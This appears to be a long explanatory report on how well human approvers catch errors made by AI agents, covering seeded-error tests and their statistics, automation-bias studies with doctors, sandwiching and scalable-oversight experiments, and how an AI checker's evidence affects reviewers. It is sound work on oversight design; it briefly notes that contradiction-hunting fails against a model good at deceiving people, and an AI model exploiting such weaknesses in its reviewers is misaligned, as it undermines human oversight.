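| Law | File a brief that relies on a ruling a higher court has since overturned | File the same brief with a ruling that still stands |

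Unrealistic seeds distort the result. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the altered X-ray images, and the ratings implied that 34% of such images at the airport looked unrealistic. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object, and in others it lay where nobody would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. A screener can spot these threats without being good at finding real weapons. Similarly, an approver could pick out the seeded payments in an office test if they were all for round numbers.

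Seeds can also change the behavior they measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that adding known targets reduces the problem. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only one display in ten had a T. They found more of the real targets when the researchers added displays with a T and told them afterward where it was. When students had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the added displays contained that letter.

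Searching for letters is much simpler than judging an agent's actions, so the effect on approvers may differ. Still, the results suggest that seeding many wrong payments may raise approvers' catch rate for payments, at least while the test continues, but do little for their catch rate for privacy errors. That improvement alone may justify regular seeding. A firm that wants to measure how well its approvers perform without this help needs to keep the seeds rare, which makes the test slow. For an approver who answers 60 requests a day, one seed a day makes up less than 2% of the work, and 30 seeds take six working weeks.

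### How much 24 catches out of 30 prove

Suppose an approver catches 24 of 30 seeded errors. The observed catch rate is 80%, but another 30 errors of the same kind might have given a somewhat different result. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With p the observed rate, n the number of seeds and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

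For p = 0.8 and n = 30, this gives (0.864 ± 0.157) / 1.128, or roughly 63% to 90%. The firm should report the whole range, because it might make different decisions at each end. In the earlier cost example, missed actions would cost an average of $37 per request at a catch rate of 63% and $10 at 90%. If the firm can tolerate $25 per request, it can't tell from this test whether the approver is good enough.

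Quadrupling the number of seeds roughly halves the width of the interval. With 96 catches out of 120, the observed rate is still 80%, and the interval is about 72% to 86%.

The same calculation applies to false rejections. If the approver refuses 4 of 120 good actions, the observed rate is 3%, with an interval of about 1% to 8%. Good actions are plentiful in ordinary work, so a firm can measure this rate more precisely, provided someone has confirmed that the actions were good. The firm should count the good twins separately, since they are harder to tell from bad actions than most requests are.

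An overall rate can hide a serious weakness. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes similar tests for the systems that oversee AI at research organizations, recommends reporting results by type of task as well as overall. The 24 catches might break down like this:

| Type of error | Caught | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive deletions | 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
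| Wrong payments | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| Privacy violations | 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |

This approver may be a good choice for deletions. The firm should send requests that could violate privacy to someone else or run a larger test, because ten seeds are too few to tell whether the approver misses a quarter of privacy violations or three-quarters.

The formula assumes that each seed provides independent evidence about the same approver. If ten people each judge three seeds, the combined results help estimate the group's average but provide very little information about any one person. Answers from the same person also tend to be similar, so the average is usually more uncertain than the formula suggests. The interval accounts only for chance, not for unrealistic seeds or for approvers being more careful because they expected a test.

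A small test is more useful for identifying a bad approver than for certifying a good one. If someone catches 3 of 30 errors, the confidence interval for their catch rate is about 3% to 26%, which is enough reason not to rely on them for those actions.

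## How non-experts and specialists compare as judges of expert-level AI work

A firm choosing between a generalist and a specialist as approver needs to know how much better the specialist is likely to be. The fairest way to compare them is to give people with different training the same AI output, some of it wrong. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where doctors train in well-defined stages and researchers can test people at each stage on the same cases. Much less comes from law and programming.

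### Skilled non-experts with a search engine

In *GPQA* (2023), Rein and colleagues had specialists in biology, physics and chemistry write difficult multiple-choice questions. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% correctly. People who held or were working toward doctorates in other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing among the four options. They could search the web freely but could not use AI assistants, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average.

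The gap between specialists and non-experts is probably wider here than in ordinary work, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists got right and other people got wrong. Even so, able people with a search engine could seldom pick out the correct answer when it was listed in front of them. Specialists also got about a third of the questions wrong, and leading AI models have since overtaken them.

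Searching online can also make non-experts more confident in a wrong answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people without specialist knowledge long answers written by GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. The participants knew that the AI was usually right but sometimes wrong. After their research, they were more confident in its answers, including the incorrect ones, whether or not they had a research guide written by the AI. A firm that tells approvers to look things up before approving an action may therefore make them more confident without improving their decisions.

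### Doctors given wrong AI advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

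In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 20 radiologists in training. Ten were early in their training, and ten were near the end and had completed a breast imaging rotation. Each read 15 invented cases and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening. Every case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was right for some readers and badly wrong for others.

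| Experiment | Who judged | Correct with right AI advice | Correct with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammogram ratings | Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| | Very experienced | 82% | 46% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, next step for the patient | Early-stage trainees | 77% | 45% |
| | Advanced trainees | 91% | 89% |

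In the mammogram experiment, the three groups performed almost identically when the AI's advice was right. The most experienced group did better only when the AI made a mistake, so a hospital that watched all three work with a reliable AI would have had no reason to prefer that group. Records of ordinary approvals likewise don't show which approvers would catch a mistake.

Differences between their tasks help explain why the advanced trainees did far better against wrong advice than the very experienced radiologists. The trainees read written descriptions of the images, so they only had to know what the findings implied, not spot them. About half the estimates they saw were wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points, which gave them plenty of reason to distrust the advice. The radiologists had to judge the images themselves, and the wrong suggestions came after ten correct ones in a row. Their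 situation is closer to approving the actions of a mostly reliable agent.

Each group had only ten trainees, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the groups is too large to attribute to chance. If these rates applied to the earlier cost example, missed errors would cost about $55 per request with an early-stage trainee and $11 with an advanced one.

The advanced trainees could also tell which advice to distrust. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. For early-stage trainees, the medians were 4 and 3. Clinicians in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 40% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not track the AI's accuracy. An approver's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they need help, particularly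 if they have less training.

### Knowing about AI and knowing the field

Training people in the weaknesses of AI is cheaper than training them in medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

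These doctors named the correct diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91% in the group with unaltered advice. The 76% covers all six cases, three of which had unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, these doctors were right about 62% of the time on the three with planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. The trial had no group without the course, so the course may have reduced the effect, but it did not eliminate it.

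Medical training may not protect doctors either when a case is outside their knowledge. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 doctors to treat 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw the outcome after every decision, so they could have discovered this.

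Most of the doctors did not notice that the drug worked equally well for patients the AI had labeled highly sensitive and for the others. They gave it to 89% of the first group and 56% of the second, and afterward rated its effectiveness at 70 and 51 out of 100, when the right answer was 50 for both. In another experiment, the doctors also failed to notice that the drug did nothing at all. Anonymous internet users had shown the same pattern in an earlier study by the same researchers, though they were not told that the labels came from an AI.

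Nobody could have learned about this disease in medical school, so the experiment tested general skill at weighing evidence. Doctors showed no clear advantage over anyone else, which gives firms a reason to doubt that seniority or a demanding qualification in another field makes someone a better approver.

### The form of the advice

The way an AI presents its answer can matter as much as the reader's experience. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists with an average of almost 14 years in medicine. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from images and short descriptions. Some had no help, while the others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possibilities, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis.

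When the AI gave a single diagnosis and it was wrong, radiologists repeated it 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. When the AI gave a ranked list and the first item was wrong, they repeated that item 63% to 80% of the time. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning repeated a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time. They were also the most accurate group overall, with an accuracy 12 percentage points higher than that of radiologists without AI.

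The same kind of specialist might reject about 70% of wrong answers in one format and 30% in another. Some of that difference may come from the cases. GPT-4 was wrong on five of the 20 cases in the first format, seven in the second and four in the third, and its errors in the list format may have been more convincing. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes without any AI. Even so, this experiment suggests testing a list of alternatives before adding one as a safeguard.

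### When the AI is better than its approver

Specialists also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examined how doctors judged images of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI supported it, while non-experts were more likely to let the AI correct a wrong one. The statistical evidence for both differences is fairly weak, but they are consistent with broader research. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that people distrust and override algorithms in about three-quarters of studies on the subject, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

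Overrides of this kind limit what a specialist can add. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who used the AI 69%. When people were better than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone. In an experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

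The overall loss may not hold generally. Recchia and colleagues point out that it disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people made decisions, as approvers do. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which Medical Economics also cites, found that doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone.

A short calculation shows how a competent reviewer can lower accuracy. Let a be the share of the AI's answers that are right, c the reviewer's catch rate and f the false-rejection rate, as before. Let r be the chance that a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer replaces it with the right one. The share of final answers that are right is

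a·(1 − f) + (1 − a)·c·r

Suppose the AI is right 83% of the time. A specialist catches half of its errors, corrects half of those, and wrongly rejects 10% of its good answers. The final answers are then right 79% of the time (0.747 + 0.0425), four points less than with the AI alone. To break even, the specialist could wrongly reject no more than about 5% of the good answers. This limit falls as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good answers to wrongly reject.

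This specialist can still be worth keeping in an approval step, because accuracy counts every error equally and an approver's two kinds of error seldom cost the same. An approver also only has to stop the wrong answer, not supply the right one. In this example, the specialist stops 8.5 bad actions and 8.3 good ones out of every 100. At the costs in the earlier example, those refusals save the firm far more than they cost. If blocking a good action cost as much as letting a bad one through, the specialist would add almost nothing, and the firm would still have to pay for the specialist's time.

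### Solving a case and checking a proposed answer

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a system that diagnoses patients step by step. Several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, weigh the cost of each test and debate the possible diagnoses. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

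The doctors were generalists. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* (박, 2026) says that doctors without reference materials scored 22% on the 304 hard cases. It also notes that hospitals would normally send patients like these to specialists or a team, so the comparison doesn't show how a specialist in the right field would have done. It does show that an AI can far outperform the doctor most likely to be on duty.

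Suppose a hospital asks one of these generalists to approve the system's diagnoses and, to keep the doctor independent, reveals each one only after the doctor has made their own. If the doctor refuses whenever the two differ, they will catch nearly all of the AI's errors but also reject most of its correct diagnoses. The doctor solves 36% of the cases and the AI 83%. Even if the AI solves every case the doctor does, the doctor agrees with only 36/83, or 43%, of the AI's correct diagnoses, and so refuses at least 57% of them.

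An approver in this position has to check the answer some other way, and often can. A generalist who would never have thought of a rare infection can read about it, learn that it occurs only in people who have been to a certain region, and ask whether the patient has traveled there. A blood test may settle the matter. In programming, a failed test reveals a bug to someone who could not write the fix. In law, a paralegal can confirm that a cited ruling exists, but a lawyer has to judge whether it supports the argument.

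Experiments have had mixed results on how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 doctors at four levels of experience diagnosed rare blood diseases, first alone and then with a list of ten suggestions from an AI. Less experienced doctors improved significantly with the list, so some of them recognized a diagnosis they had not thought of. Specialists in blood diseases did not improve significantly. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, the doctors often failed to improve and sometimes got worse.

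However, people do not automatically recognize a better answer when one is available. In a randomized trial of 50 doctors, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to an AI did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the AI alone scored higher than they did. The doctors either did not ask for the AI's better answers or did not accept them. The non-experts who took the GPQA test also had trouble recognizing the right answer, although it was always one of four options.

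Solving a problem and checking an answer are different skills that draw on some of the same knowledge. They differ most when an answer comes with evidence that the approver can verify directly, such as a test result. They overlap most when the answer rests on an overall judgment, such as which of two similar tumors a tissue sample shows, because the approver has to know what the right tumor looks like to reject the wrong one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to check. Non-experts therefore tend to defer in the cases where they could contribute least.

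Microsoft's study measured how well doctors solved cases themselves, so it doesn't show how often any of them would catch the system's errors. Measuring that would require an experiment in which generalists and specialists see the system's diagnoses, including the roughly 50 wrong ones among the 304, and decide which to accept.

### When specialists disagree

A catch rate is meaningful only if someone can tell which actions were bad. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out research projects and write reports on them. Fifty people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI each chose the better of two reports, with five people judging each of ten pairs. Two people who judged the same pair chose the same report only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

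One way to interpret this number is to suppose that one report in each pair really is better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability q. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.58

which gives q = 0.7. A single qualified rater would then choose the worse report three times in ten, and a majority of five would do so about one time in six. A perfect judge would agree with any one rater only 70% of the time. A firm that scored its approvers against one specialist's opinions could therefore mark a perfect approver wrong on 30% of the cases.

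Artiles and colleagues also tested an AI judge, GPT-5.5, which agreed with individual raters 68% of the time. With so few reports, the true figure could plausibly be from 54% to 80%. On the assumptions above, 68% is close to the maximum possible. The AI may judge these reports well, or it and the raters may respond to the same superficial qualities, such as fluent writing. It is impossible to tell which from agreement figures alone.

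Some of the pairs may also have no better report. Two competent reports on unrelated ideas can each have merits that reasonable people weigh differently. The disagreement is then a matter of taste, and asking more raters would produce a clearer majority without getting closer to a correct answer.

Raters who disagree about which report is better might still agree that one of them contains a fabricated result. Specialists can usually determine whether the code does what the report says, but there may be no definite answer to whether the project deserves another month of computing time. An approval prompt that reads only "Approve this research?" combines these two questions, so when someone answers it wrongly, the firm cannot tell whether they missed an error or have different priorities.

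More specific questions seem to produce more agreement. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), experts judged AI answers about the news against detailed written standards for neutrality and source quality. Their agreement scores, corrected for chance, were between 0.69 and 0.83. On that kind of scale, the 58% agreement for research reports comes to about 0.16. The tasks were very different, so the standards may account for only part of the gap. The paper also comes from Forum AI, a company that builds automated evaluations from expert judgments.

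Goldfarb and colleagues also draw on older research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and its practitioners get enough feedback to learn them. A radiologist who recommends a biopsy learns within days whether there was a tumor. Someone who chooses which research projects to back may wait years to find out whether a project was worthwhile, and never learns what the rejected ones would have produced. Long experience is therefore weaker evidence of good judgment in choosing research projects than in radiology.

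When specialists still disagree after seeing the same evidence and answering the same specific question, an approval is a judgment call and can't be correct in the way a diagnosis can. The firm has to decide in advance who makes it. If two qualified engineers disagree about whether a slower but safer migration is worth a day's delay, their disagreement doesn't show that either is incompetent, and the person accountable for the delay and the data should decide.

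## Giving non-experts AI help: the sandwiching experiments

A firm without enough specialists could give its non-expert approvers an AI assistant. The assistant might explain a database command to the office manager, or look up how long the firm must legally keep invoices. But the assistant can be wrong, and the manager may be no better at spotting the assistant's mistakes than the agent's.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test such help, called sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the design in detail. It has three roles:

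- **The non-experts** understand the task and do their honest best, but lack knowledge or skills they would need to do it alone or to check the AI's work.
- **The model** has most of the necessary knowledge but does not reliably give good answers.
- **The experts** can do the task and judge the result. They stay out of the experiment until the end, when they score it.

Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor could read, along with outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. The non-experts have to get only sound advice from it, without consulting a doctor or a medical book. They might ask the model each question in many different ways and keep only the advice that it gives consistently and for plausible reasons. Doctors then check that advice.

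The experiment has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try a method of supervising the model and adjust it until they are convinced it works. The experts then compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and run the inner loop again. They finally judge whether methods of this kind work for the task and, if not, how often they fail and how much harm the failures would do.

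The non-experts have to decide for themselves when to stop, because in real use nobody would tell them they were wrong. If an expert gave them hints, a good result might be due to the hints.

If office managers with an AI assistant caught as many bad database commands as administrators do, and wrongly rejected good ones at the same rate, a firm could let them approve such commands without an administrator. That result alone would not justify letting them approve contracts, or relying on the same method with a different model. But if a method worked on the first attempt across many tasks and with increasingly capable models, people would have some reason to trust it on work that no expert can check. Research on scalable oversight looks for such methods, so that people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

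### The first test

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran a simplified version with ten people, five for each of two tasks. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes.

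Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI assistant, then a different 100 alone. They could ask the assistant anything and reset the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer. They could not search the web.

| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
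| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, a person using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best result. The largest improvement over unaided people was 36 points, in the combined votes on the reading task.

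The participants described their methods in their notes. Some asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. Others turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions. On the reading task, participants asked for a quotation from the story and then looked it up. An approver could use this last method whenever an assistant can point to a record, such as a contract clause.

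The combined votes come from only eight people, four per task, because Bowman and colleagues left one person out of each group. Those two had scored 84% and 89% working alone, well above the model, so they did not fit the role of non-expert. Leaving them out makes sense for the design, but it also removes people the model might not have helped.

The experiment also made the task easier than real supervision. An answer key took the place of the experts, and participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which methods worked. The feedback probably made little difference to the scores, since accuracy rose by less than one point on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. But participants never had to judge for themselves whether their method was good enough, as an approver must.

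Their confidence suggests they would have found this hard. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, and 19% of those answers were wrong. If these had been requests to approve an action, the group would have approved about 16 bad ones with full confidence.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed these data and suggested a simpler explanation for the gain on the exam questions. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. They sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. A repeat of the experiment showed a larger difference, 3.6 against 5.8. If cross-examining the model had produced the correct answers, one might expect more messages on the questions answered correctly.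 However, people may also have talked longer about harder questions.

A rough calculation shows how far the simple strategy could go. Let k be the share of questions that a person knows and a the share that the model gets right. Someone who answers what they know and defers on the rest will score

k + (1 − k)·a

On the exam questions, people alone scored 57.2%. If k is the share of answers they knew, and they guessed among four options on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, so k is about 0.43. The model alone also scored 57.2%. If people used the model's answers whenever they did not know, and the model was equally accurate on those questions, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. Participants with the model's help scored 75.4%.

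This close match does not prove that people used the strategy. The calculation assumes that people know exactly which questions they can answer, and that the model is as accurate on the other questions as it is on those. The model is probably less accurate on the others, because the questions people can answer tend to be easy ones.

On the reading task, the same calculation gives 72%, five points below the actual score. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on this task. Participants could check the model's quotations against the story, so some of the gain may have come from checking. They may also have asked better questions, since the model's own score rose to 67% when the researchers had it reason step by step.

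The strategy's advantage over the model alone is k·(1 − a), the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. With the exam figures, the advantage is 18 points. If the model were right 90% of the time and people knew as much as before, it would be about four points, and at 99% less than half a point. The real advantage would probably shrink faster, because a better model would be increasingly likely to answer correctly whatever the person knows.

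For a non-expert judging whether a migration is technically right, k is close to zero, and so is the gain. k can stay large for questions about what the user wants. The head of sales in the earlier example knew that some customers order by phone, and a more capable model would not have this information unless somebody provided it or recorded it where the model could look.

### When people had little knowledge to add

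Recchia and colleagues then tested people on questions they were unlikely to know. In their first study, 192 people answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned an AI model for as long as they liked and answered again. The instructions included the methods that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants.

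When the researchers asked the model directly, it answered three of each person's four questions correctly. People scored about 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying its direct answers. The half who first read arguments for both options scored 73%, while the others scored 69%. Telling people about a possible bonus made no clear difference.

Each of the 192 people faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. These published counts imply a catch rate of about 37.5%. Since overall accuracy was 71%, people must also have rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers (the false-rejection rate).

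Even the 37.5% overstates how well participants checked the model. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer when the participant asked, so there was no error to catch. In another 12, the participant learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules or seems to have clicked the wrong option. That leaves 40 people, or 21% of the 192, who caught the model in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from what it told them. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

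In the first study, participants spent only about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. In the second study, described earlier, 106 freelancers in the UK checked GPT-4's answers online, half of them with a research guide that GPT-4 had written. Each freelancer worked through 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

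The group with the guide scored 73% and the group without it 74%. Each person could spend about 16 hours on research, but neither group did better than someone would have by immediately accepting every answer. The guide may have failed because it was poor. Specialists thought only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

The increase in confidence described earlier, including confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers, occurred even among participants who earned an extra $15 per correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have trusted the conclusion more each time they confirmed one. An approver could make the same mistake with a payment by confirming that the supplier exists and that the amount matches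 the invoice, without checking that the bank account is correct.

Another ten people searched the web without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that people research better when the AI's answer is hidden, but the range suggests that who does the checking can matter more than whether they have AI help.

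### Evidence helped more than verdicts

Google DeepMind's experiments tested the parts of an AI assistant's help separately. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. This resembles an approval step in which one AI produces something, a second AI checks it, and a person decides.

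The assistant broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The assistant was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for an unaided person. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and unaided people did better.

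The researchers tested whether the assistant could still help people on these difficult sentences. They compared a group without help to nine groups that saw different parts of the assistant's output, with about 72 people in each group. The table gives the results for some of these groups, split by whether the assistant's verdict was right, though some groups never saw the verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
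|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower |

Seeing the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped people most when the assistant was right and misled them most when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Only search results with quoted evidence clearly raised accuracy over all 280 sentences. Some of the quotations may have been useful even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion.

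Jain and colleagues then combined the two kinds of judgment. They used the assistant's verdict where its confidence was high. For the other 280 sentences, 15% of the set, they used a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence. This raised accuracy over the whole set to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone and 89.3% when the people had no help.

In a later round, after the pool of raters had more practice, unaided accuracy over the whole set rose from 75% to 83%. Showing evidence no longer made a clear difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output, with verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate than giving them no help. An assistant that helps a firm's new approvers could therefore be making them less accurate a few months later.

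These results suggest that an approval screen should show a checker's findings before its conclusion. If a checker has counted the customers that a command would delete and found that some have no email address, the office manager should see those records first. As with lists of effects, this works only when the approver can interpret what they see.

### Law students reviewing court cases

When someone does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can issue a default judgment, a ruling for the other side without a trial. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. Its staff have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request.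 Four percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 10% had errors that should have reduced the amount awarded.

The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and links to the supporting passage in the court papers. They tested it with 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and then up to ten minutes per case. Some saw the assistant's recommendations and others worked only from the papers and a checklist.

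With the assistant, students' average accuracy on the seven requirements rose from about 88% to 94%, and they needed 26% less time. They caught 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much money, compared with 11 of 18 without the assistant. They also caught 9 of 11 defects that should have ended the case, compared with 8 of 11 without the assistant, but this sample is too small to show a difference.

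The assistant helped most when students had to find a fact in a long file. Errors about the balance of the debt fell by 62%, and errors about the date of the last payment fell by 47%. Case files are about 55 pages long, and the assistant took students straight to the right line. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for other tasks where checking an answer is faster than finding it.

The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, so the students added only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. They caught most of its errors but accepted some wrong recommendations on issues that unaided students got right. Students with the assistant were slightly less accurate than the assistant alone at judging whether the amount requested matched the original complaint.

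These results are better evidence about partly trained people than about complete non-experts. Law students know how to read a complaint, and the checklist had already turned the law into specific questions. An office manager asked to approve a database command would have neither advantage. Still, a firm could create similar conditions for a routine type of approval by having a specialist write a checklist once and training a few people to use it.

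### Small questions in place of one large approval

All the help described so far comes after the AI has produced its answer. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) instead ask people questions before the work begins. Their method is for people who want software but cannot program. Such a person might write only "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform," leaving the AI to make hundreds of decisions that they could neither specify in advance nor check in the finished code.

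The method works in four steps:

1. An AI system divides the project into a tree of smaller topics, such as user accounts or the layout of a page.
2. It takes one topic at a time and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know."
3. It summarizes what it has learned and revises the remaining topics to fit.
4. When no topics are left, it writes a requirements document that describes what the software should do.

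Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 37 projects based on real websites. They listed each site's requirements and measured how many the AI's document met.

| Model that wrote the document | No questions | Ordinary chat | Small questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The 54% improvement reported in the abstract is Gemini's relative gain over ordinary chat, from 36% to 55%. For Claude, asking small questions scored only two points higher than asking nothing. Even the best documents missed about a third of what the user was supposed to want.

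The "users" in these tests were also AI models that had the full list of requirements and were told to act like non-experts. A real person may not know what they want until they see it, and may give inconsistent answers. Only one real non-expert tried the method, on ten projects, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions.

Small questions mostly help establish whether an action is what the user wanted. They could have helped the office manager, who could easily have answered "Should customers without an email address count as duplicates of each other?" But the agent would have had to notice the problem before it could ask, and if it had noticed, it would probably have written a better command. The answers also don't show whether the finished code follows them. Zhou and colleagues leave the supervision of code to future work, and warn that an early misunderstanding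 can grow as the system builds on it. They do not intend the method for safety-critical work.

### Beating simple deference

AI help for approvers should beat simple deference to the AI as well as unaided judgment, because a firm that only wants the AI's answer can have it without paying an approver. A firm will probably test the help by comparing people who have it with people who don't. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, that comparison would have shown a gain of about 16 points, but people would have done better still by accepting everything the model said.

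When a question has only two options, rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one. The earlier formula for accuracy with a reviewer then shows that the reviewer beats the AI alone only if

(1 − a)·c > a·f

When the AI is right 75% of the time, the catch rate has to be more than three times the false-rejection rate. For Recchia's participants, it was about twice as high. When the AI is right 95% of the time, the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the false-rejection rate, and at 99%, more than 99 times.

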